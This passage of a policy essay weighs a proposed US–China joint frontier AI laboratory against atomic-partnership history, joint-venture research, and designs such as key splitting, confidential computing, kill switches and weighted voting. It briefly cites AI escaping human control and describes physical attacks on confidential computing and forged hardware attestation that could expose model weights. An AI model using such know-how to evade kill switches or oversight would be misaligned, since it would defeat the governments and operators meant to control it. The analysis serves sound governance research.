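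The costs in these examples are far too low for a war between two nuclear powers. Under the assumptions of the first row, if a fight cost each side 25 or more, no shift from even odds could break the deal, because even a rival certain to win would offer its partner at least as much as the partner could get by fighting today. Nuclear weapons therefore make it unlikely that the United States and China would go to war over a laboratory. They do much less to hold the laboratory together, since recalling staff and keeping chips at home would be far less destructive than a war. If advanced AI weakened nuclear deterrence, the cost of fighting would fall for whichever side had the AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the commitment problem contributes to a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence.

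Fearon also identifies a remedy, which is the best theoretical support for a shared laboratory. The problem may disappear if the rising state can reliably transfer some of the sources of its new power to the other state, which it may want to do to avoid an attack. Europe's great powers once practised compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. A laboratory that gave both owners every new model would provide this kind of compensation continuously.

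Weights are much easier to transfer than chips, data centres or factories, so the compensation would be incomplete. The side making a transfer may also fear that the other will use it to press for more. Partly for this reason, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad in 1939, and the Soviet Union invaded. An American government asked to hand over some of its chips might have the same fear. Powell finds that concessions need not lead to a fight if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. The danger comes from a concession that changes it a great deal at once, and handing over the full method for building an automated AI researcher might do that.

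### How much power a lead would bring

Whether a technical lead could shift the odds by 20 points depends on what the leading side could do with it. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because the country would still have to apply the technology to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, and sometimes that might be unworkable.

CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power between the two countries. It could speed up economic growth, give one country more influence over the world's information, create new military capabilities, escape human control on a large scale, or have indirect political effects. Growth takes years to turn into power, and most new weapons need factories and testing, but a lead in finding weaknesses in computer networks could matter within weeks. Losing control of an AI system could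 weaken the leading country, so hurrying to get ahead is also risky.

The commitment problem would be worst when one country is close to AGI and the other is not, because the trailing country can still act but may soon be unable to. CNAS treats this as one of four phases, between the present, when both countries are pursuing AGI, and a later stage when one of them has it. It advises Washington to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which amounts to planning the declining side's move in Fearon's model. The phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or in secret. Gradual arrival would make a bargain easier, but secrecy could lead a worried government to act against a lead that did not exist.

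CNAS also doubts that China is pursuing AGI as single-mindedly as Silicon Valley is, though it thinks the goal is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. If that difference lasted, the Americans in a joint laboratory might set its direction because they cared more about the outcome. CNAS does not recommend such a laboratory. It wants Washington to ensure that American resources and technology do not help China's AI development, and to keep diplomatic channels with China open.

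### Would a laboratory at the frontier remove the reason to cheat?

Goldstein and Salib rely on the laboratory's place at the frontier to reassure each owner that the other has nothing better. This reassurance is sound if any secret project has to start from nothing. If the joint model has a capability of 100 on some scale and a national project, with fewer chips and weaker staff, can reach only 60, the secret model is useless to its owner, who already has a better one. The larger the laboratory's advantage, the less either government would gain from building its own model.

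An owner that wanted to cheat could train its copy of the joint model further. If the joint model's capability is 100 and a private method adds 5, the cheating owner has 105 and its honest partner has 100. Raising the joint model to 200 leaves the gap at 5 if the method adds a fixed amount, and widens it to 10 if the method adds 5 per cent. Keeping the laboratory far ahead of the rest of the world therefore does not reduce the cheater's advantage, since the cheater always starts from the laboratory's latest model.

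The secret project would also be cheap for either government. A hundred researchers using agents at OpenAI's median October rate would spend about $60 million in a year of 250 working days. Even at the $23,000 a day that Udinmwen reported for the heaviest users, the bill would be under $600 million. Chips for experiments would cost extra, but improving an existing model takes much less computing power than training a new one.

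Each owner would receive frontier agents from the laboratory and half of the inference compute to run them, and could use both for private research. Goldstein and Salib could reply that the best scientists would all be in the joint laboratory because it would pay the most, but that answer is weaker than it would have been a few years ago. In OpenAI's November survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

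Inspectors would find this hard to detect. Scher and colleagues plan to begin by checking whether chips are training new models or running existing ones, but chips used by research agents are also running existing models. Their draft therefore also bans some kinds of research and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. Computing power is also easy to move between uses. When OpenAI restricted work on its strongest class of models in August 2026, the chips assigned to that class fell by 59 per cent in a week, and about 85 per cent of the freed capacity went to other models.

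A better defence of the plan is that a small private gain may not matter much. A model slightly better than its rival would probably not move the odds of winning a conflict by 20 points. If the gain came from extra training on one version of the joint model, the laboratory's next release could also make it worthless within months. But if it came from a new method, the cheating owner could apply it to every later release.

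Even a lasting gain would need time to become decisive. With *g* at 0.7 and nobody catching up, a private one-month lead would take about three and a half years to grow to one year. With *g* at 0.3, it would take more than eight. A partner with good intelligence services would have a fair chance of discovering the project in that time and copying the method. If *g* rose to 3 because AI systems were doing most of the research, the same lead would reach one year in about ten months. Goldstein and Salib's argument is therefore reasonable at the speeds METR measured in 2026, but becomes much weaker if research accelerates as in Anthropic's scenario.

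Secret projects would also weaken the joint laboratory. A researcher with a valuable idea could give it to the laboratory, where both countries would benefit, or take it home. Goldstein and Salib count on ideas flowing freely between colleagues, but a government with a private project would want its people to listen carefully and say little. The original problem was that a country could share an inferior model and keep a better one, and it could now do the same with ideas. If progress in the laboratory slowed, neither owner could easily tell whether the research had become harder or its partner's scientists had begun to hold back.

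## What happened in the Anglo-American atomic partnership and in 50–50 companies

The closest historical match for a shared laboratory with one partner in the lead is the atomic bomb project that Britain joined in 1943. Britain and the United States were allies fighting the same enemies, so their partnership had better prospects than a US–China one would. Companies owned equally by two firms are a less exact match, but there have been thousands of them, and researchers have counted how many last.

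### How Britain lost its lead

Britain was ahead at first. In 1941 a British committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible and might take as little as two years to build. That October President Roosevelt suggested that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill did not reply until December. British officials doubted that the Americans could keep secrets, although a Soviet spy had already passed the British committee's report to Moscow. The two programmes stayed separate.

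American money and industry soon put the United States ahead of Britain. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, told Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should propose a merger while it still had something to offer. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American war research, had already decided that the United States could manage alone. In December Roosevelt agreed to share only what Britain could use during the war. Britain stopped sending scientists in retaliation, and the Americans then stopped sharing anything.

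British officials estimated that building a bomb without American help would take about 20,000 workers and that the reactor alone could take five years, probably too late to affect the war in Europe. They advised approaching the Americans again before going ahead alone. By the spring of 1943 Bush and Conant wanted a few British scientists back, especially James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, but Britain still needed a deal more than the United States did.

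### The terms agreed at Quebec

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. They agreed that their countries would never use the bomb against each other, and that neither would use it against anyone else, or tell anyone else about the work, without the other's consent (text reproduced in Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943).

The agreement set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington with three American members, two British and one Canadian. The committee was to agree the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant, all "subject to the control of the respective Governments". The agreement had no clause on how the committee should vote.

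Other clauses were less equal. Because the United States was paying most of the production costs, the president would decide what commercial benefit Britain could get from atomic energy after the war. Scientists working on the same research would exchange information fully, but sharing information about the design and operation of large plants would require special arrangements, which the committee would approve case by case. This clause mattered most in practice because the plants were American. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, used it to keep British scientists away from much of the work.

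The committee met only eight times in its first two years. One of its decisions concerned a joint British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal that was working on reactors. The United States let the laboratory's scientists see data from American research reactors but not from the reactors that produced plutonium for the bomb, and told them nothing about plutonium's chemistry.

The Quebec Agreement's rule against telling third parties had more force when the United States invoked it. In 1944 the Americans learned that Britain had secretly promised to share some nuclear information with France. They objected that this violated the agreement, and Britain did not keep its promise.

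Britain used its right of consent once. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records that at the Pentagon on 4 July 1945, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson reported his government's agreement to the use of the bomb against Japan, and the committee took note. The two governments wanted the same thing, so the episode shows little about whether Britain could have stopped the bombing. The weapons, aircraft and crews were all American, so a British refusal would have caused Washington a diplomatic problem but would not have physically prevented the bombing.

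Britain did benefit from the partnership. Its scientists worked on several parts of the project, and four of them became group leaders at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. They took home much of the knowledge that Britain later needed, though with gaps, notably in how to work plutonium metal.

### How the promises ended

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944 that full atomic collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials could not find their copy of the agreement. Someone had apparently filed it with papers on naval equipment because the bomb project's code name, Tube Alloys, seemed to refer to boiler tubes.

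In November 1945 President Truman and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum with Canada calling for "full and effective cooperation". Officials began drafting a successor to the Quebec Agreement that would replace the duty to obtain consent with a duty to consult. According to State Department minutes, the US secretary of war, Robert Patterson, told the committee that the new text would completely supersede the old one, including the president's power over Britain's commercial use of atomic energy.

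Britain and the United States never settled what "full and effective cooperation" meant. According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later American summary by Arneson, Britain wanted help with the reactors it planned to build. Truman replied in 1946 that the phrase covered only basic science. Attlee complained that the Americans were keen to cooperate over uranium ore, which benefited them, but much less keen when Britain would benefit. No court or arbitrator could rule on the phrase's meaning, and the committee responsible for settling such questions had failed to agree.

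Congress then ended most of the sharing by law. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) put off sharing even industrial information until there were enforceable safeguards against its use for destruction. The act kept secret data from every foreign country, including Britain, and some British scientists lost access to papers they had written. The arrest of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union while working in Montreal, hardened opinion while Congress was debating the bill.

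The Quebec Agreement was so secret that the senators who wrote the act did not know about it. Churchill made it public in a Commons debate on 5 April 1954 (Hansard, 1954). He blamed Attlee's government for letting the agreement lapse, while Attlee said that he had upheld it and that the act had stopped the Americans from honouring it. Senator Brien McMahon, after whom the act is usually named, had told Churchill that the act would not have existed if he had seen the agreement, though he may have said this out of politeness. A congressional committee had learned of the agreement in May 1947, and several members were furious that Britain had a say over an American weapon.

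### What Britain gave up in 1948

Uranium was Britain's last strong source of leverage over the United States. Under a 1946 arrangement, the two countries split new ore equally, although the American programme was far larger. By the end of 1947 Britain had more than 3,000 tons that it could not yet use, while the United States was running short.

The American negotiators wanted the ore and an end to the consent clause. Forrestal's notes, in *Memorandum of Conversation*, describe a meeting between officials and two senators in November 1947. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, whose support mattered for the Marshall Plan of aid to Europe, said that if the talks failed he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term help to Britain, which badly needed the money.

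Britain's negotiators had orders not to give up a pound of uranium, but they agreed that the United States would receive all the ore from the Belgian Congo, then the main source, for two years, and that Britain would run down its stockpile. The new arrangement, dated 7 January 1948, also ended Britain's right of consent. Robert Lovett, the American under secretary of state, was pleased, and told Congress that on information "we stand to learn more than we give" (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948).

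The Combined Policy Committee continued to meet after 1948, but it could no longer restrain American use of the bomb. In December 1950, during the Korean War, Attlee flew to Washington, worried that Truman might use the bomb in China. *Memorandum for the Record* (Jessup, 1950) describes Truman promising not to consider this without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put the promise in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it any better. His advisers then persuaded him to replace the promise with a vaguer statement, and American officials asked the British to delete the original from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged but kept it in their own files.

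The record only partly fits the definition of capture. During the war, the rules called for joint control, but the Americans generally got their way on what to build and what to reveal, much as Britain had in Sudan. However, Britain had accepted a junior position in the agreement itself, so the partnership was unequal from the start. After the war, the United States dropped even the appearance of joint control, stopped cooperating and then renegotiated.

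Britain kept its bargaining power over uranium for a while because it physically held material the Americans needed. In a joint AI laboratory, a trailing partner would be in a stronger position if it supplied something its partner could not quickly replace, such as electricity or a rare skill. Ideas it had already handed over would not protect it in this way.

### Sharing resumes between two nuclear powers

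Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, partly because of the 1946 act. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet launch of Sputnik had shaken American confidence. In 1958 Congress changed the law to allow exchanges of weapons data with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own, a condition that only Britain met.

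American and British officials signed a new agreement in July 1958. In August their weapon designers met, and the Americans described nine designs and the British seven. The British had solved some problems that the Americans had not, and one British scientist thought his side gained two years from the talks.

The 1958 agreement commits the two governments to much less than the Quebec one did, but it has lasted far longer, and in 2024 they extended it indefinitely. According to the amended text in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (2014), each country shares information only when it judges that doing so will help and will not put its own security at unreasonable risk. Neither has a veto over the other's weapons. Britain kept its own programme but soon came to depend on American missiles and materials.

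Britain got more from Washington once it needed Washington less. The trailing owner of a joint AI laboratory might conclude from this that it should keep a national programme alive as insurance. Both governments would have good reason to do so, but each would see the other's programme as preparation for a breakout.

It is uncertain how far this case applies to rivals. A written right lasted less than five years between two countries that trusted each other enough to share a laboratory in wartime, so one between rivals would probably be weaker still. But Britain gave way partly because it relied on American money and protection, and China relies on neither. If China lost influence in a joint laboratory, it would be more likely to leave than to accept a junior place, so the pressure that left Britain a dependent partner could instead break up the laboratory.

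### Why a learning partner needs the other less

Management scholars have described the same process in joint ventures, companies that two or more firms create and own together. Inkpen and Beamish (1997), in *Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures*, call a venture unstable if the relationship between its owners undergoes a major change that at least one of them did not plan and considers premature. They argue that shifts in bargaining power cause this instability. Typically, a foreign firm brings technology and a local firm brings knowledge of the market, the officials and the workforce. Once the foreign firm has learned how to operate in the country, it no longer needs its partner, and the original bargain is obsolete.

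Suppose two firms earn 100 a year together from a joint venture and could earn 20 each alone. Each can bargain for what it would earn alone plus half of the extra the venture produces.

| Who has learned the other's skills | Foreign firm alone | Local firm alone | Foreign firm can demand | Local firm can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| The foreign firm | 60 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
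| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In the first row, equal shares match what each firm could bargain for. In the second, the foreign firm still gets 50 under the contract but could earn 60 by leaving, so it will ask for better terms. The local firm will do better to accept any terms that leave it more than 20 than to refuse. In the third row, the firms could earn a combined 120 separately but only 100 in the venture, so they will probably part.

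One owner would probably capture the laboratory if only that owner learned from the other, and the partnership would probably break up if both learned equally well. Goldstein and Salib want ideas to flow freely in both directions, which would protect the weaker owner from capture but make it easier for either owner to leave. They could reply that the laboratory would keep producing new knowledge, so neither owner would ever finish learning. That answer holds as long as the joint work stays clearly better than what each could do alone.

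Inkpen and Beamish offer a theory, and learning does not always end a venture. A foreign firm may not want to run the local business itself, and people who have worked well together for years may not want to stop. Both reasons to continue would be weaker in a laboratory whose owners each regarded AI as vital to national security.

### Do equal shares make a venture less stable?

Researchers disagree about whether shared control hurts joint ventures. The Canadian management scholar J. Peter Killing studied 37 of them for *Strategies for Joint Venture Success* (1983) and found that those run by one parent company did better than those managed by both. When both parents managed, decisions took longer and managers had to satisfy two head offices.

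Joel Bleeke and David Ernst, consultants at McKinsey, examined 49 alliances between large companies in "The Way to Win in Cross-Border Alliances" (1991) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. About 60 per cent of the alliances with evenly split ownership succeeded, compared with 31 per cent of those in which one side held more. In so small a sample, that gap is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance. Bleeke and Ernst also found that more than three-quarters of the alliances that had ended did so because one partner bought the other out.

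Later academic work has mostly supported even splits. Linda Longfellow Blodgett (1992) found that partners with equal shares were less likely to renegotiate ownership. Kevin Steensma and Marjorie Lyles (2000) studied 121 ventures in Hungary and found that lopsided control led to conflict between the parents, which made failure more likely. But Charles Dhanaraj and Paul Beamish (2004), using records of nearly 13,000 foreign subsidiaries of Japanese companies, found that the survival rate rose with the Japanese parent's stake, so evenly split subsidiaries survived more often than those in which the parent held a small stake, but less often than those in which it held a large one.

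Studies reach different results partly because they measure different things. Killing asked who managed the business, while Bleeke and Ernst asked who owned it, and two firms can own equal shares in a company that only one of them runs. Some studies count a buyout as a failure and others as a sensible end. Partners of similar strength also tend to choose an even split, so equal ventures may last because the partners were well matched. If so, writing equal shares into a charter would not make a venture between unequal partners more stable.

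### TNK-BP: equal owners and a contested manager

TNK-BP was one of the largest 50–50 companies ever formed. In 2003 the British oil company BP and a group of Russian billionaires known as AAR combined most of their Russian oil businesses in it. Each side owned half and appointed half the board, but BP chose the chief executive, an American named Robert Dudley. Having a manager from one side should have avoided the delays Killing described.

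The company was very profitable, but by 2008 the owners had fallen out. AAR accused Dudley of running the company for BP's benefit and wanted it to expand abroad, where it would have competed with BP. BP believed that AAR was trying to seize control. The board was evenly split, so neither side could outvote the other.

The dispute then moved outside the boardroom. Russian security officers searched the company's offices. Immigration officials limited visas for its foreign staff, and a court order barred 148 specialists on loan from BP from working there. Dudley left Russia in July 2008, complaining of harassment, and tried to run the company from a secret location abroad. Observers still disagree about how far the Russian government directed any of this. Officials who controlled the visas could remove one owner's people without taking over the board or changing either owner's shares.

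That September BP agreed to replace Dudley, and the owners added three independent directors to break ties. This worked for about two years. In 2011 BP made a separate deal with the state oil company Rosneft to explore the Russian Arctic and exchange shares. AAR argued that BP had promised to pursue Russian projects through TNK-BP, and it won an injunction in London that helped stop the deal. Independent directors then resigned, and in 2012 the board lacked the quorum it needed to make decisions.

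Rosneft bought out both owners in March 2013 for about $55 billion. BP had invested roughly $8 billion and received about $19 billion in dividends over the decade, so the venture was a great success for its shareholders. Oil kept flowing during the disputes because the wells did not need new board decisions every month. A laboratory would be more vulnerable because each training run and release would need a board decision.

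### Arm China: a dismissed manager with the company seal

Arm, a British company owned by Japan's SoftBank, designs the processors in most of the world's phones. In 2018 it sold 51 per cent of its Chinese business, Arm China, to a group of mainly Chinese investors and kept 49 per cent.

In June 2020 Arm China's board voted seven to one to dismiss the chief executive, Allen Wu, over an investment fund he had set up. Arm and Hopu, the largest Chinese investor, both supported the dismissal. But Wu was the legal representative, who acts for a company under Chinese law, and he held the registered seal used to stamp its contracts and official filings. Without the seal or control of the legal representative's role, the board could not register his successor, and Wu went on running the company and insisting that he was its lawful head.

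The owners needed almost two years to remove Wu. In April 2022 officials in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative, and the company had a new seal made. Wu continued to challenge the decision.

The manager, Wu, had captured the company from both main owners, who were on the same side, so this was neither deadlock nor capture by a partner. An AI laboratory's system administrators could be in Wu's position, and they would be harder to remove, because a registry can recognise a new seal but cannot recover the key that decrypts the model weights.

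The dispute ended when an authority in the host country recognised one side's paperwork. If the Chinese and American governments disagreed about who directed the laboratory, officials in each country could recognise a different person.

### What governments lack that firms have

The companies had a legal protection that a joint laboratory would lack. AAR could stop BP's deal with Rosneft because BP, which has its headquarters in London, had to obey an English court. No court has that kind of power over Washington or Beijing. Even for the companies this protection was limited, because English judges could do nothing about the visas of BP's staff in Moscow.

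The owners of TNK-BP could also sell. Once a buyer made an offer, the owners were arguing about price instead of control, and money is easier to divide. Neither superpower would let a third country buy the other's half of a frontier laboratory, and one could hardly buy out the other, because money would do little to make up for falling behind.

Governments can also link a dispute over the laboratory to trade, arms control or chips, so the owner with less technical knowledge might still have a strong bargaining position. Vandenberg linked uranium to the Marshall Plan in this way, but that helped the United States, which was already ahead. China's control of rare earths would give it more leverage than Britain had in 1948.

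The break-up of a joint laboratory would also harm outsiders more than the break-up of a joint company. When two oil companies end a joint venture, outsiders seldom notice, and the wells pass to a new owner. If the United States and China closed a joint laboratory in anger, they would probably go back to racing each other on AI.

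## Designs meant to prevent deadlock, collusion and capture

Britain had a say in its atomic partnership with the United States as long as it held uranium that the Americans needed. Planners of international AI projects have looked for leverage that a weaker partner could keep for longer, such as part of a decryption key or a switch that stops a data centre. Others would rely on voting shares or on choosing carefully where to put the machines. Nearly all of these remedies reduce one danger but increase another.

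### Dividing the key

A laboratory can encrypt its model weights, so that anyone who steals the files also needs the key to read them. The key is short, typically 32 bytes even when the weights fill terabytes, and the owners have to decide who holds it. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) shows how to divide a key into *n* pieces so that any *k* pieces can rebuild it, while *k* − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

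Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three pieces should recover it. The laboratory picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The pieces are the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Two points fix a line, so any two holders can work out its height at x = 0, which is 7. One holder can't, because lines through a single point can cross x = 0 at any height. If the rule is three of *n*, the laboratory uses a parabola, which takes three points to fix. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number, so that every possible key is equally likely to someone with too few pieces.

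A laboratory with two owners has three obvious ways to use the method.

| Pieces needed | Who can open the model | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One of two | Either owner alone | Either can take the model |
| Two of two | Only the two owners together | Either can block the other |
| Two of three, with a neutral holder | Any two of the three | Any two can exclude the third |

Under Goldstein and Salib's plan, either government can use finished models without the other's consent, since both receive them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a partnership of American allies, includes a similar option in which licensed companies or agencies in each member country receive the weights if security is good enough. Sharing models this way prevents partners from withholding them from each other, but each new copy is another target for theft.

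A two-of-two rule suits models that the owners have not yet agreed to release. Unlocking a model takes both owners' pieces of the key, so each has a veto that no court has to enforce. But Shamir warned that giving every member of a suspicious group a veto "can paralyze the activities of the group". An owner could also deliberately destroy its piece and lock both owners out permanently.

A neutral holder removes that threat, because the other two pieces still work. It also ends the deadlock, since an owner that cannot persuade its partner can turn to the neutral holder. But either country could then open a model with the neutral holder against the other's wishes, so both would compete for its favour. The neutral holder also could not protect the rest of the world, because the two owners can open the model without it.

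Shamir's method also allows unequal shares. Suppose the United States and China each hold two of six pieces, and two outside countries hold one each. If five pieces are needed, both owners and at least one outsider must agree. That rules out collusion by the two owners and capture by either, but each owner can still block everything. Lowering the requirement to four ends the deadlock but removes both protections, because the two owners could act without the outsiders, and either owner could act with both outsiders against its partner.

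### After the weights are unlocked

The key protects the weights only while nobody is using them. Chips compute with encrypted numbers too slowly to be useful, so the laboratory has to decrypt the weights on a machine located in some country. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a window of vulnerability that only protected hardware can close.

The proposed hardware offers "confidential computing". A protected chip encrypts its memory with keys that the machine's operator never has. It also produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, so that someone far away can check the program before trusting it. On Nvidia's current chips, this protection covers the weights in the processor, in the AI chips' memory and on the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A Chinese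 official could in principle check that a server in Virginia was running the agreed program before releasing China's piece of the key. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the protection slows a small language model by less than 7 per cent and a larger one by almost nothing.

Confidential computing was designed to stop attackers who control a machine's software. It offers much less protection against someone who can open the case and attach equipment to the wiring. Makers of server chips gave up some physical protection to cover more memory, and researchers have since exploited this by tapping the line between processor and memory. The government that hosts a data centre controls the building, so it could gain the physical access needed for such an attack.

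The owners would also have to trust the manufacturer. *Crypto x AI* points out that nothing in the design prevents a chip maker and a spy agency from producing valid signatures for a machine under their control. They might not be able to read a protected machine that was already running, but they could add a false one to the network. Nvidia is American, so Beijing would have to believe that Washington had never asked it to do this. If the laboratory used Chinese chips, Washington would have the same worry about Beijing.

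*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping model weights in a few heavily guarded places, and warns that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to achieve. In a joint laboratory, the two owners are also the states most capable of stealing the weights, so each would need to inspect the defences without learning how to defeat them.

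### Dividing the model

Another approach is never to put the whole model in one place. Cryptographers can split every weight into fragments and have several parties compute on the fragments without revealing them to one another. This would remove the period when the whole model is exposed, but it is far too slow. *Crypto x AI* reports that the best system of this kind takes about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) from a model with seven billion weights. At that rate, a 400-token answer would take about 33 hours.

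Giving each party some of the weights unencrypted is much faster. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) asked how much training a party would need to rebuild the part it lacked. In tests on image classifiers and game-playing systems, the difficulty depended more on the type and position of the missing weights in the network than on their number. Game-playing systems were harder to rebuild because the party lacked records of how the trained system had played. They thought the method might work where training is very expensive.

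If China ran the first half of a model and the United States the second, each token would require a signal to travel from Beijing to Washington and back. The 11,000-kilometre crossing takes at least 55 milliseconds each way by optical fibre, which would normally limit any one conversation to about nine tokens a second. That is fast enough for a person reading along but slow for agents with long tasks. Each side would also see everything that passed in and out of its partner's half, and those records would probably make it easier to train a replacement for that half.

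*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way for many participants to train and run a model that none of them ever holds in full. Its security depends on the assumption that the model needs far more computing power than any participant has. This may be true of a network of volunteers, but it is false of the United States and China, since either could train a frontier model alone.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

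Each of these technical devices either leaves both governments with a veto or takes it from one of them. Planners can also decide openly which government will have the final say. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most detailed plan of this kind, modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

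The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. China could join later as an ordinary member. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it assumes Washington would refuse to include it, and leaves Taiwan out to make Chinese membership more likely.

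Votes would follow investment. The United States would have 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not attacked members or tried to train frontier models without permission. Later investors could buy the last 23 per cent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or deciding which values developers train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

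Washington could therefore block any decision, and any four of its eight allies could together block a major one. China could not block any decision, since even if it bought the whole 23 per cent, it would fall well short of the third of the votes needed to stop a major one. The nine founders would together have 67 per cent, just over two-thirds, so they could outvote everybody else when united.

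The allies' protection is also weaker than it looks. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares but could not vote. If they bought all 23 per cent and the project counted only the remaining votes, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5 per cent. It would then have a two-thirds majority by itself, and only the rule about six founders would restrain it. Forethought's draft treaty text omits that rule.

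Technical safeguards would back up the voting rules. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches that could shut them down. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights, and any six could unlock the model. Forethought wants these measures mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project once AGI exists. On a plain reading, though, six allies could unlock the model without the United States, and an American government that had insisted on 52 per cent of the votes would probably object.

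Countries in good standing would get cheap but limited access to models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade. The plan offers outsiders better terms than Goldstein and Salib's does, and nine governments would find it harder than two to run a cartel. But the founders would decide who was in good standing, and could withdraw the benefits from a country that displeased them.

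The plan avoids deadlock between the United States and China mostly by giving up joint control. China would be a minority shareholder in an American-led project. Forethought accepts that such a coalition is less likely to include China than a project led by the United Nations, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. It prefers the coalition partly because a UN project would be more vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council.

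A rival excluded from an international project may build its own. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the Soviet Union launched Intersputnik, its alternative to Intelsat, in 1971, but it stayed small. A Chinese alternative to an American-led AI project would start with companies that are only months behind the frontier and already have many foreign customers.

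Intelsat's early agreements were explicitly temporary, and the United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, its share could not exceed 40 per cent, and an American company stopped managing the system. Forethought's proposed treaty would also be temporary, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Satellites never gave Washington the power to ignore its partners, but a country that controlled AGI might have that power by the time it had to renegotiate. Setting a date in the treaty does not solve this problem, which is an example of what Fearon calls the commitment problem.

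### Shares in a company

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a model that would not need a treaty to start. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. Rival governments could invest too, with each country perhaps limited to 20 per cent. Bostrom argues that laws protecting property are older and better tested than any institution diplomats might invent for AI. He also expects powerful people in many countries to defend a company they partly own.

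A board that decides by majority does not need two governments to agree, so deadlock between them is unlikely. Outsiders would also gain. Bostrom puts the Gini coefficient for share ownership around the world at 0.90 to 0.92, which is less unequal than the 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. But people too poor to buy shares would depend on a government or charity to buy them on their behalf.

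Bostrom suggests separating ownership from control by issuing several classes of share, with one, ten or a thousand votes each. The highest classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. If a company had 990 shares with one vote each and ten with a thousand votes each, a foreign government that owned 200 of the one-vote shares would receive a fifth of the profits but cast less than 2 per cent of the votes.

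The host country would have more power than any shareholder. If the company were American, the US government could forbid it to release a model or sell one abroad, and could block foreign investors from gaining control. Bostrom therefore wants the host to promise not to nationalise the company, and wants the company to put some data centres and copies of its weights overseas, so that a seizure at home would not include them.

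He also suggests a subtler kind of kill switch. Several countries would each hold a key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the machines by withholding their messages, but five could not. With only two countries, the designers would still have to choose between letting either one stop the machines alone, by requiring two messages, and letting them do so only together, by requiring one.

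Bostrom accepts that a stake of this kind would not currently persuade rivals of the United States to give up their own AI programmes, though it might make those programmes less urgent. Under both his plan and Forethought's, China would receive a share of the profits but have little power to stop anything.

### Plants on everyone's soil

In 1946 American advisers tried to design an international project that no host could usefully seize. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the plants that could make material for bombs. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, led the committee on atomic energy, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal did most of the work.

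The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance". A government could still seize the plants on its own territory, but that would be a clear sign of warlike intent, and the other countries could use their own plants to respond without first voting on a punishment.

A joint laboratory could split its chips equally between data centres in the United States and China. If either country seized its half, the balance of computing power between them would not change. If the United States instead hosted four-fifths of the chips, a seizure would leave it with four times as much computing power as China.

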